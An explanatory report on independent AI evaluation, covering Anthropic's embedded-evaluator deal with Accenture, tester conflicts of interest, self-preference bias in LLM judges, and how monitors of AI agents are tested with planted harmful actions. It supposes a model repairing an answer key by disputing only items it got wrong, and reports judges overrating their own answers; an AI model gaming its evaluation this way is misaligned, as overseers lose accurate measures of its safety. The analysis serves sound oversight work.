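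On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

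Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, writes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt the models it will now evaluate.

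Anthropic makes a reasonable case for going ahead. It considers the work too urgent to wait for a better funding system, and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. No such system exists yet. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it test the models. The deal isn't exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. Accenture intends to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

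On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what independence should mean for evaluators. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that, at a minimum, frontier AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

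Accenture seems to meet the first condition because it is a separate public company, but it plainly fails the second. The third condition covers payment that depends on results and "other reward". Neither company has announced any such payment, but a partner's future business could become a reward even if no contract mentions it.

A limit on income from one client wouldn't catch this conflict. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year. If it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion in equal payments over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue, far below any threshold in use. A firm of that size can afford to lose Anthropic as a client, which counts in its favor. But Faculty is much smaller, and its staff may depend heavily on this one contract. Accenture would also lose more than the fee if it published something damaging about Claude, because it would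 be criticizing a product it has built a business on.

The first consideration in the US rules for financial auditors is whether an arrangement gives auditor and client a mutual interest, and this one does. Accenture's evaluators may still find real faults, and Anthropic may fix them. The arrangement is weakest for results that Anthropic will show to outsiders, such as a statement that its monitors work, because Accenture's own customers are among the people such a statement would reassure.

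Anthropic also keeps more control over evaluators it hasn't worked with before. It reserves the right to approve their reports, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The safeguard testing could include Anthropic's safety classifiers and monitors, but the announcement doesn't mention graders or reward models. If Accenture tests judging components, a second evaluator with no commercial ties to Anthropic should recheck a random sample of the work.

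### METR's ties and its reply

METR looks like a natural choice for that second evaluator, and Anthropic is in talks with it about embedded evaluations that METR would fund. But the Straits Times reports that some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, don't consider METR independent either, because it has connections to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI developers or the people who run them.

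This reply addresses the suspicion that developers pay METR's wages, but not the whole criticism, because an investor in Anthropic isn't necessarily an AI company or an executive of one. If a donor to METR also owned Anthropic shares, they would gain from a favorable report even if Anthropic gave METR no money. Friendships and shared careers can also create the kind of sympathy that Moore and colleagues describe, which no donation policy can remove.

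A tester that reports "no funding" may still have received help in kind, such as the free computing credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation. Those credits gave the company under investigation some say over how much analysis was possible.

METR reported gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March and helped find new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's over the summer, which would be surprising if it simply wanted to protect Anthropic. A critic can answer that nobody knows what a less friendly tester would have found. A repeat test by people without the ties would settle that question. Excluding METR would leave it open and remove one of the few organizations that have attacked internal monitors.

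METR could answer much of the criticism by naming its large donors and stating which of them hold stakes in AI developers. Staff with close personal ties to a developer could recuse themselves from testing that developer's components. The drawbacks of both measures would be small compared with losing the organization's expertise.

### Pooled funding and the supply of testers

Under a pooled system, developers pay into a common fund, and someone else chooses and pays the testers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund of this kind under an independent nonprofit, with possible help from philanthropists. Kalkar and colleagues work out the steps in more detail:

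1. A law obliges companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems will need.
2. An oversight body decides which organizations are qualified to test.
3. Qualified organizations bid by submitting a plan for the test. A committee with rules on conflicts and recusal, meaning that conflicted members step aside, checks the quality of each plan before it compares costs.
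4. If several bidders are good enough, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition.
5. The company can object to a tester because of a documented conflict or a lack of skill, but it can't pick a replacement.
6. The fund pays as the tester completes agreed stages of the work. Neither a favorable verdict nor a longer list of failures earns more.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original testers could veto its use. The repeat tests would serve the same purpose as the engineers' second measurements of the chimneys in Gujarat.

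Other industries have parts of such a system. Publicly traded US companies must pay a fee to support the board that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and vehicle makers, and separate committees review its research. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Because of the trust, Meta is not a party to the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish the trust.

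Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They favor moving away from having companies pay their own auditors, but they find little evidence on the alternatives and don't yet recommend one. They see promise in having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive is stronger for some judging components than for others. An insurer might care a great deal about a monitor that prevents expensive accidents, but less about a benchmark grader that scores too generously, since that seldom leads to a claim.

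The harder objection is that there are too few testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate advanced AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. A fund can only assign the testers available, and each conflict-of-interest rule reduces their number.

Suppose five qualified testers have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of finding a particular fault in a grader. An owner who knows this and wants a clean report hires the last one, so the chance of finding the fault is 30%. Choosing a tester at random raises it to 64%, the average of the five. If the two best testers are busy, a random draw from the other three gives 50%, which is still better than the owner's choice but loses about two-fifths of the gain.

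Secrecy rules could make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but if the bar covered whole organizations rather than just individuals, each evaluation organization could serve only one developer at a time and would depend entirely on that client.

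Money seems to be the smaller obstacle. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget, so a few developers could start a fund without waiting for a law. They would have to commit several years of money in advance and give up the right to withdraw it after a bad report. A voluntary fund would do nothing about developers that refuse to join, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want legislation.

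Because testers are scarce, it makes sense to reserve outside assignment for the components whose verdicts the public or a regulator relies on, such as the safety evaluation grader and the monitor of internal agents in the hypothetical inventory. The owner can test the rest with its own staff or contractors it chooses, and an outsider can rerun a random sample of those tests. An organizer without a fund can still ask several qualified testers for plans and have someone outside the company pick one at random. The developer can place the full fee with a third party before testing begins, so that it can't withhold payment after seeing the findings.

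### Conflicts to disclose, manage or forbid

An organizer can use the following list before signing a contract and again whenever the testing team changes. "Forbid" applies to the lead tester and anyone who rules on the results. If the only qualified person has a forbidden tie, that person can advise the team under someone else's leadership, and the published report should explain why.

| Conflict | Treatment | What to do |
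|---|---|---|
| The tester built, trained or adjusted the component | Forbid | Let the person answer the testers' questions instead |
| Pay, bonus or future work depends on the verdict or the number of faults | Forbid | Pay for completed stages of the agreed plan |
| The tester holds shares directly in the developer | Forbid | Allow supporting staff to hold shares if they disclose them |
| The tester has other significant business with the developer | Forbid | Use the firm for internal tests, and have an outsider recheck any published result |
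| The developer can end the contract because of a finding | Forbid | Place the fee with a third party in advance |
| The tester recently worked for the developer, or is discussing a job or a sale of its business | Manage | Set a cooling-off period, or remove the person while talks last |
| One developer supplies a large share of the tester's income | Manage | Set a limit, or agree on several years' work that the developer can't cancel |
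| The developer approves individual testers | Manage | Accept objections only in writing and for a stated conflict, security risk or lack of skill |
| The developer supplies computing credits or equipment | Manage | Fix the amount before testing and publish it |
| The tester has close friends or relatives at the developer | Manage | Have that person step aside from tests of its components |
| A donor to the tester has a stake in the developer or a rival | Disclose | Name the donor and the stake, and keep the donor away from the work |
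| The tester owns the developer's shares through an index fund | Disclose | Record it in a public register |
| The tester sells evaluation services and gains when judges look unreliable | Disclose | Publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the test |

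## Checking for models that judge themselves or their relatives

Testers with no stake in a developer can still get biased results if they use a judge model that is related to the model it judges. The judge may overrate its own output (self-preference) or the output of models from the same developer or line (family preference), and a contract cannot rule out either bias.

### How a model comes to judge itself

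The clearest case is a model that grades its own answers. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how seven models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each grade every response from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous), and all three are among the seven models tested. They also grade other models from their own developers, including Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate at 2.3%.

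The panel has judges from three companies, but Opus, a Claude model, decides most close cases, including those about Claude models. Opus carries 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 5%, and a response fails if the weighted score reaches 1.7. If Opus gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the score is exactly 1.7 and the response fails. If Opus and Gemini both give a 1, GPT-5.4 has to give at least a 4 for the response to fail. If Opus and GPT-5.4 both give a 1, the response passes even if Gemini gives a 5.

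Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human verdicts, which is a good reason. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, and GPT-5.4 came last, with a failure rate of 58%, despite having a quarter of the panel's weight. But a panel can agree well with humans overall and still err in favour of one model family. Reporting agreement separately for each family's responses would show whether this panel does.

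Models can also be related through shared training data, which is harder to see. If one company trains a model on text that another company's model wrote, the two may write alike and rate the same things highly, even though their names don't show the connection. Researchers call the resulting bias "preference leakage". An evaluator who picks a judge from a different company should therefore also ask where the judge's training data came from.

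A model can also help build or repair an evaluation that people later use to test it. If it writes the questions, it may leave out situations it handles badly. Repairs can do more damage, for example if a developer asks a model to find mistakes in an answer key and it disputes only the items it got wrong. Correcting those items can only raise its score, while mistakes that gave it undeserved credit stay in the key.

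### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it reached AL5.

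Claude also supplied the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the rating. This meant no model had to assess its own investigation, but a tendency to overstate Claude's role could affect both steps.

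Most studies of self-preference measure which answer a judge picks or how it scores an answer, so they don't show whether a model overstates or understates its share of joint work. Even a modest error could matter. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the grader rates a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 but makes no other errors. If x is the true share at AL4, the reported share is x + 0.1(0.9 − x). A reported share of 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%.

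The February figure makes a constant error of that size less likely. If the same grader had made that mistake in February, the reported share could have stayed below 1% only if less than a tenth of the work was at AL3. The evidence for the rise is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact level.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same index with their own data and third-party validation. Outsiders could validate the index inexpensively by rating 300 random tasks. If the true share were 26%, their estimate would fall within about 5 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. The records are confidential, but the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host could read them on site.

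### Why a high win rate doesn't show self-preference

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's is not enough to detect self-preference, because a model with better answers should pick them more often.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B each judge contests between the two models' answers. Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave itself 50%. A panel of three unrelated models gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. Compared with that panel, Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points and Qwen underrated itself by 2.2, even though Qwen gave itself the higher share of wins.

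A model with a low win rate can also be biased toward its own answers. A weak model may lose most of the contests it judges and still rate its answers higher than other judges would.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen and colleagues call the unrelated panel's verdict a gold judgment, which is a kind of reference answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Two models answer the same question.
2. One of them judges the pair twice, with the answers in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first answer cancels out.
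3. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judge the same pair, and the majority verdict becomes the gold judgment.
4. The researchers subtract the win rate under the gold judgment from the win rate that the judge gave itself.

The study used 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering everyday requests, translation and truthfulness. On the everyday requests, large models showed little bias. Qwen2.5-14B overrated itself by 2.1 points, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, weren't consistently fairer, and one overrated itself by 4.8 points.

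The method depends on the accuracy of the gold panel. On 100 questions that people also judged, the panel gave the stronger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, and the two agreed on 74% of individual contests. That is respectable, but a panel that can be off by 3 points can't reliably establish a bias of 2 points.

### Regression against human scores

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, researchers also have to allow for strictness. A judge that scores everything generously isn't favoring itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, their model is:

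judge's score = a + b × human score + g × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + f × (1 if it is a sibling's) + error

Here a measures the judge's general strictness, b measures how closely it follows human scores, g is self-preference and f is family preference. In the paper's illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives the rival's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

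Three people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated itself, mainly because it scored its own answers too harshly on faithfulness to the source text.

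The biases were small, but so were the differences between the models' scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bias, so the choice of judge could decide which one came out ahead. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated bias from future scores. This works only if the judge otherwise scores answers the way people do. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, would appear to favor itself.

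### Matching a wrong answer with another wrong answer

Subtracting a gold judgment can give a badly wrong estimate of bias when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a tiny model deserves to win 8% of its contests against a much larger one. If it judges them by guessing, it gives itself the win in 50% of them, and the method reports a bias of 42 points even though the model has no preference.

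Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this with a matched baseline:

1. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or inferior, and a reference model's answer was better.
2. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own bad answer over the better one.
3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and record the probability again.
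4. They subtract the second probability from the first. What remains is the extra support the judge gives an answer for being its own.

In a test that reused the answers from Chen and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning, which is what guessing would produce. It gave other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance, so the apparent bias disappeared.

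Across 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it supported its own inferior summaries about 20 points less than other models' inferior ones.

The effect didn't disappear everywhere. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating the right ones, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction. The figure comes from only 50 questions, because a strong model makes few mistakes.

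The method would overstate self-preference if the replacements were more obviously wrong than the judge's own answers, and understate it if they were more convincing. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again with replacements from models of similar accuracy. The findings held both times.

People who use the judge's scores may care less about whether it favors its own answers or is guessing, because a judge that gives a wrong answer a 50% chance of winning is a poor judge either way. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, since switching to an outside judge doesn't help if that judge also guesses.

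### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality by comparing only answers that seem equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They then counted how often each model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. From this they subtracted how often the model picked, in both positions, an answer that neither it nor the scoring models had written.

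Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for the other answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for the other answers.

A judge can have a bias score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but its verdicts depended almost entirely on which answer came first. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and picked the other answer in both orders just as rarely.

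The quality scores are also rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counted as equal, so some pairs treated as equal in quality probably weren't. Yang and colleagues say they kept the scoring models' families out of the test, but they tested two of Google's Gemma models and used Google's Gemini as a scorer. The positive results for Gemma therefore need an independent check.

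### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

The largest recent test on current models comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions asked by practicing US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

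Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked it first overall.

Part of the 1.22 gap arises because each judge that moves its own answer up the ranking also pushes the other seven answers down. If every judge promotes its own answer by x places, it lowers the others by x/7 places on average, and the measured gap is x + x/7 = 8x/7. A gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 places.

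The comparison also treats the other seven models as the standard. If a model correctly rated its own answer highly and the others underrated it, the method would count this as bias. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so the study measures disagreement among judges better than it measures medical error.

### Family preference

Ansari and colleagues found a similar gap of 1.27 places when they compared each family's judges with outsiders, but their family average includes the model that wrote the answer, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) does separate them, because no judge graded its own answers. The study used four families of freely downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and collected 9,312 judgments.

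They show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families is a misleading measure of bias, because the result closely follows how good each family's answers are, with a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, Qwen appears strongly biased and Yi appears neutral. A better measure compares different judges' support for the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while judges from the other families gave them only 42.1%.

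By this measure, all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points each and 6.7 points overall. The result held when the researchers adjusted for blind human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Changing the panel from one that gave every family equal weight altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

### Hiding the name barely matters

Evaluators often hide model names before judging to guard against bias. Ansari and colleagues tested this precaution by having all eight models judge 200 of their questions twice, first with the names hidden and then with the names shown. The average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so hiding the names did not reduce it.

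The wording of the answers is a more likely cause of the bias than the label. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in answers from their own model family as in answers from other families. When the researchers allowed for this familiarity, the statistical effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that it does. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

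Rewriting is a useful check, but it adds another model to the evaluation, and that model may change the substance of the text. Chen and colleagues handled part of this problem well by removing DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for that experiment.

### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more. Guessing probably explains much of the disagreement. Small models guess more, which inflates their measured bias under the gold method, and the matched baseline removes that inflation.

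The studies also give judges different tasks. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked itself above 93.7% of its competitors. This can happen if Terra scores all answers strictly. Using only scores would have made Terra appear to underrate itself and hidden the bias suggested by its rankings.

Results for one line of models don't carry over from version to version either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated itself in the regression, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored other models on equal pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places too high but scored them slightly too low. Some of this variation comes from the methods, and some may come from the models. Nobody has run all the methods on the same current models to separate the two.

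The evidence suggests that many current judge models favor their own answers or those of related models to some degree, particularly when ranking open-ended answers. It doesn't provide a general estimate of this bias that an evaluator could subtract from scores.

### Errors that judges share

A judge can be free of favoritism and still miss the same errors as its relatives. If two models learned from similar data that a certain unsafe practice is normal, both will pass it, whoever wrote the answer. None of the methods above would detect this, because they test whether a judge treats its own answers differently from other answers.

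Unrelated judges can share faults too. Awuni and colleagues found that their four families together picked the first answer in 77.8% of trials, and that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If all four judges see the answers in the same order, they will tend to err in the same direction, and a majority vote won't remove those errors. Judging every pair in both orders removes this bias, though many contests then end in ties. Awuni and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), which shows that correlated errors make a panel effectively less diverse than it looks.

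The models may also share a tendency to favor longer answers. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Some of that rise may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete, but only human experts can judge how much.

### Three judges from one family

Suppose a developer plants 1,000 harmful actions to test its monitors, and each monitor misses 200. The developer combines three monitors and flags an action if at least two of them do.

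If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two miss the same action is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The panel then misses 104 actions, about half as many as a single monitor.

Now suppose that all three models come from one family and share a blind spot covering 180 of the actions. Each also misses 20 of the remaining 820 at random. On average, only one or two of those 820 will get past at least two of the models, so the panel misses about 181 actions in total. Using three models instead of one has reduced the misses only from 200 to 181.

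The developer may also trust the panel more than it should, because a unanimous verdict looks reassuring. All three related monitors pass the same 180 harmful actions, while only 8 get past all three independent monitors. If a panel flagged an action whenever any one monitor did, the independent panel's misses would fall to 8, but the related panel would still miss 180.

An organizer can check for this by counting the actions that two monitors both miss. If two monitors each miss 20% of the actions and their errors are independent, both should miss about 4%. In the example, any two of the related monitors both miss 18%. Even unrelated monitors share some misses, because some cases are hard for all of them, so a more useful baseline than 4% is the share of the same cases that monitors from different families both miss.

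### What an evaluator should require

For any result that outsiders will rely on, at least one judge should come from a model family with no known connection to the tested model, through its developer or its training data. Developers that can't send secret or dangerous transcripts to a competitor can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. That model may be a weaker judge, so it makes sense to use the strong in-house judge for most of the work, have the outside judge check a random sample, and ask people to review the cases where the two disagree.

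A panel of judges from several model families needs a limit on each family's share of the vote, or one family can still decide most cases. Removing a judge whenever its own family is under test means that different models face different panels, which can itself change the ranking. Where possible, the panel should exclude judges from any family under test. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish each model's score with and without its relatives' votes.

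The evaluator should also ask for a measured bias figure for the current version of the judge on the same task. At the hypothetical developer, human reviewers could confirm 300 harmful answers from the new flagship and 300 similarly harmful answers from another company's model to the same requests. If the safety evaluation grader passes 60 of the flagship's answers and 36 of the other model's, the measured bias is 8 percentage points (20% minus 12%), with a margin of error of about 6. At those rates, if each model gave 500 harmful answers out of 10,000, the grader would catch 400 of the flagship's and 440 of the other model's. Leaving false alarms aside, two equally unsafe models would have reported failure rates of 4.0% and 4.4%, and the developer could honestly but wrongly announce that its own was safer. The evaluator should ask for the joint misses alongside this figure, because a judge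 with zero bias can still have shared blind spots.

Finally, the developer should disclose every part that the tested model or a relative played in the evaluation. For the new flagship, the disclosure might look like this:

| Step | Model used | Relation to the tested model | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Previous flagship | Sibling | Two specialists read every question and added 50 |
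| Repairing the answer key | New flagship | Same model | People reviewed 100 random items, whether or not the model got them right |
| Grading the answers | Previous flagship | Sibling | Bias figure of 8 points, from 600 matched answers |
| Regrading a sample | Downloadable model from another company | None known | People settled every disagreement |

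## Deciding whether a judging component was wrong

A tester who reports that a monitor missed 40 harmful actions has already decided that those actions were harmful. That decision rests on a reference answer. If another model supplies that answer, a skeptic can ask who checked that model, and can ask the same about any model used to check it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses this problem in its data. Its test of code-quality judges uses 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, so the reported agreement between judge and reference is mostly agreement between two models. All the judges and agents also came from the same model family.

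In practice, the regress stops at a verdict that the owner and the tester both accept before they know which of them it favors.

### Where reference answers come from

| Source | Cost | Typical error | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | High, and rises with every case | Experts disagree, or share the judge's tastes | Whoever recruits and instructs them |
| Machine-checkable tasks | High to build, low to run | The check rejects sound work or passes incomplete work | Whoever wrote the test or answer key |
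| Planted failures | Moderate | The plants differ from real failures | Whoever designs the plants |

Experts are the usual choice for judging open-ended work. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on European executives' decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for such tasks but warns that another panel would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes impractical once the organization loses access to its experts. Losing access is less of a problem when testing a grader, because the experts label a fixed set of outputs and the owner can run each new version of the grader on that set. But an owner who has seen the labels can tune the grader to match them, so someone else should withhold part of the set from the owner.

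Whether a judge's preference counts as a fault can depend on the reference used for comparison. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove judges' preferences for features such as length. On a set of news summaries, people also scored longer summaries higher, so the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. The correction helped only where the reference didn't show the same preference. An owner and a tester who both know this could each pick the reference that suits them.

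Machine checks can be less objective than they look because a person writes them. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

Planted failures shorten the regress of judges checking other judges, because the tester knows which cases are meant to be failures. Someone still has to confirm that each planted case is harmful, and should do so before the monitor sees it. Otherwise the monitor's owner can reclassify the cases it missed as harmless.

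### What 90 out of 100 means

Suppose a tester plants 100 harmful actions in an agent's ordinary work and the monitor flags 90. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 plants of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed share, n is the number of plants and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

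(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When the monitor catches 90 out of 100 cases, the Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 88% and 92%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar answers here but fails when the monitor catches everything. For 100 out of 100, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

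The calculation assumes that the plants are independent. If the tester wrote ten variants of each of ten ideas, and the monitor catches either all the variants of an idea or none of them, the test has only ten independent cases. Catching nine of the ten gives an interval of 60% to 98%.

The interval also applies only to failures like the planted ones. Suppose that 70% of real failures resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its true sensitivity is then 75% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4), well below the interval, and planting another thousand actions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

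Whoever designs the plants therefore has a lot of influence. An owner may choose failures that its monitor already handles, perhaps because those are the ones its engineers know about. An outside tester may choose bizarre failures that no agent would produce. Each side could design half the plants, with results reported separately for each kind of failure. The set also needs harmless actions, since a monitor that flags everything would catch all 100 plants.

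### How far a model can replace the experts

Expert time is expensive, so developers would like a model to do most of the labeling and a few experts to correct it. In a common method called prediction-powered inference, the judge marks a large set of answers and experts mark a small random sample of them. Developers then use the average gap between the judge's and experts' marks on the sample to correct the judge's overall figure. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, but in a sample of 500 it passes 82% where experts pass 75%, the corrected pass rate is 73%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* explains that this method needs no explicit model of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

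Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction of its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks.

At best, the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half.

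Agreement alone says little about ρ. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000, and three judges each agree with the experts on 90% of them:

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Correct answers flagged (of 900) | Expert labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | 556 |
| Mixed | 50 | 50 | 802 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The result assumes that experts label a random sample as pass or fail, and that the judge's rate of agreement with them is between 50% and the model's own success rate. A slightly weaker form of the limit of one half also holds when the judge gives probabilities.

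A better judge raises the limit on savings, from twofold to fourfold if it makes half as many mistakes as the model. A judge can be better than the model where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialist judge. Choosing the experts' sample more cleverly can also help, though it rarely helped much with leading models in the paper's experiments.

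Dorner and colleagues also measured how many expert labels a judge could save on exam questions and chatbot conversations. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge saved less than half the labels, and often far less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses. It probably applies to a developer that grades its new flagship with the previous one, so that developer should plan to collect at least half the expert labels it would need without a judge.

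A weaker judge can do more harm if a developer skips the experts and uses the judge's answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the judge scores A at 95 and B at 85, when A actually got 85 right and B got 95.

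A grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time can still move a model's score by 10 points if all its errors run in the same direction. This weakens the common defense of a disputed grader that it usually agrees with experts.

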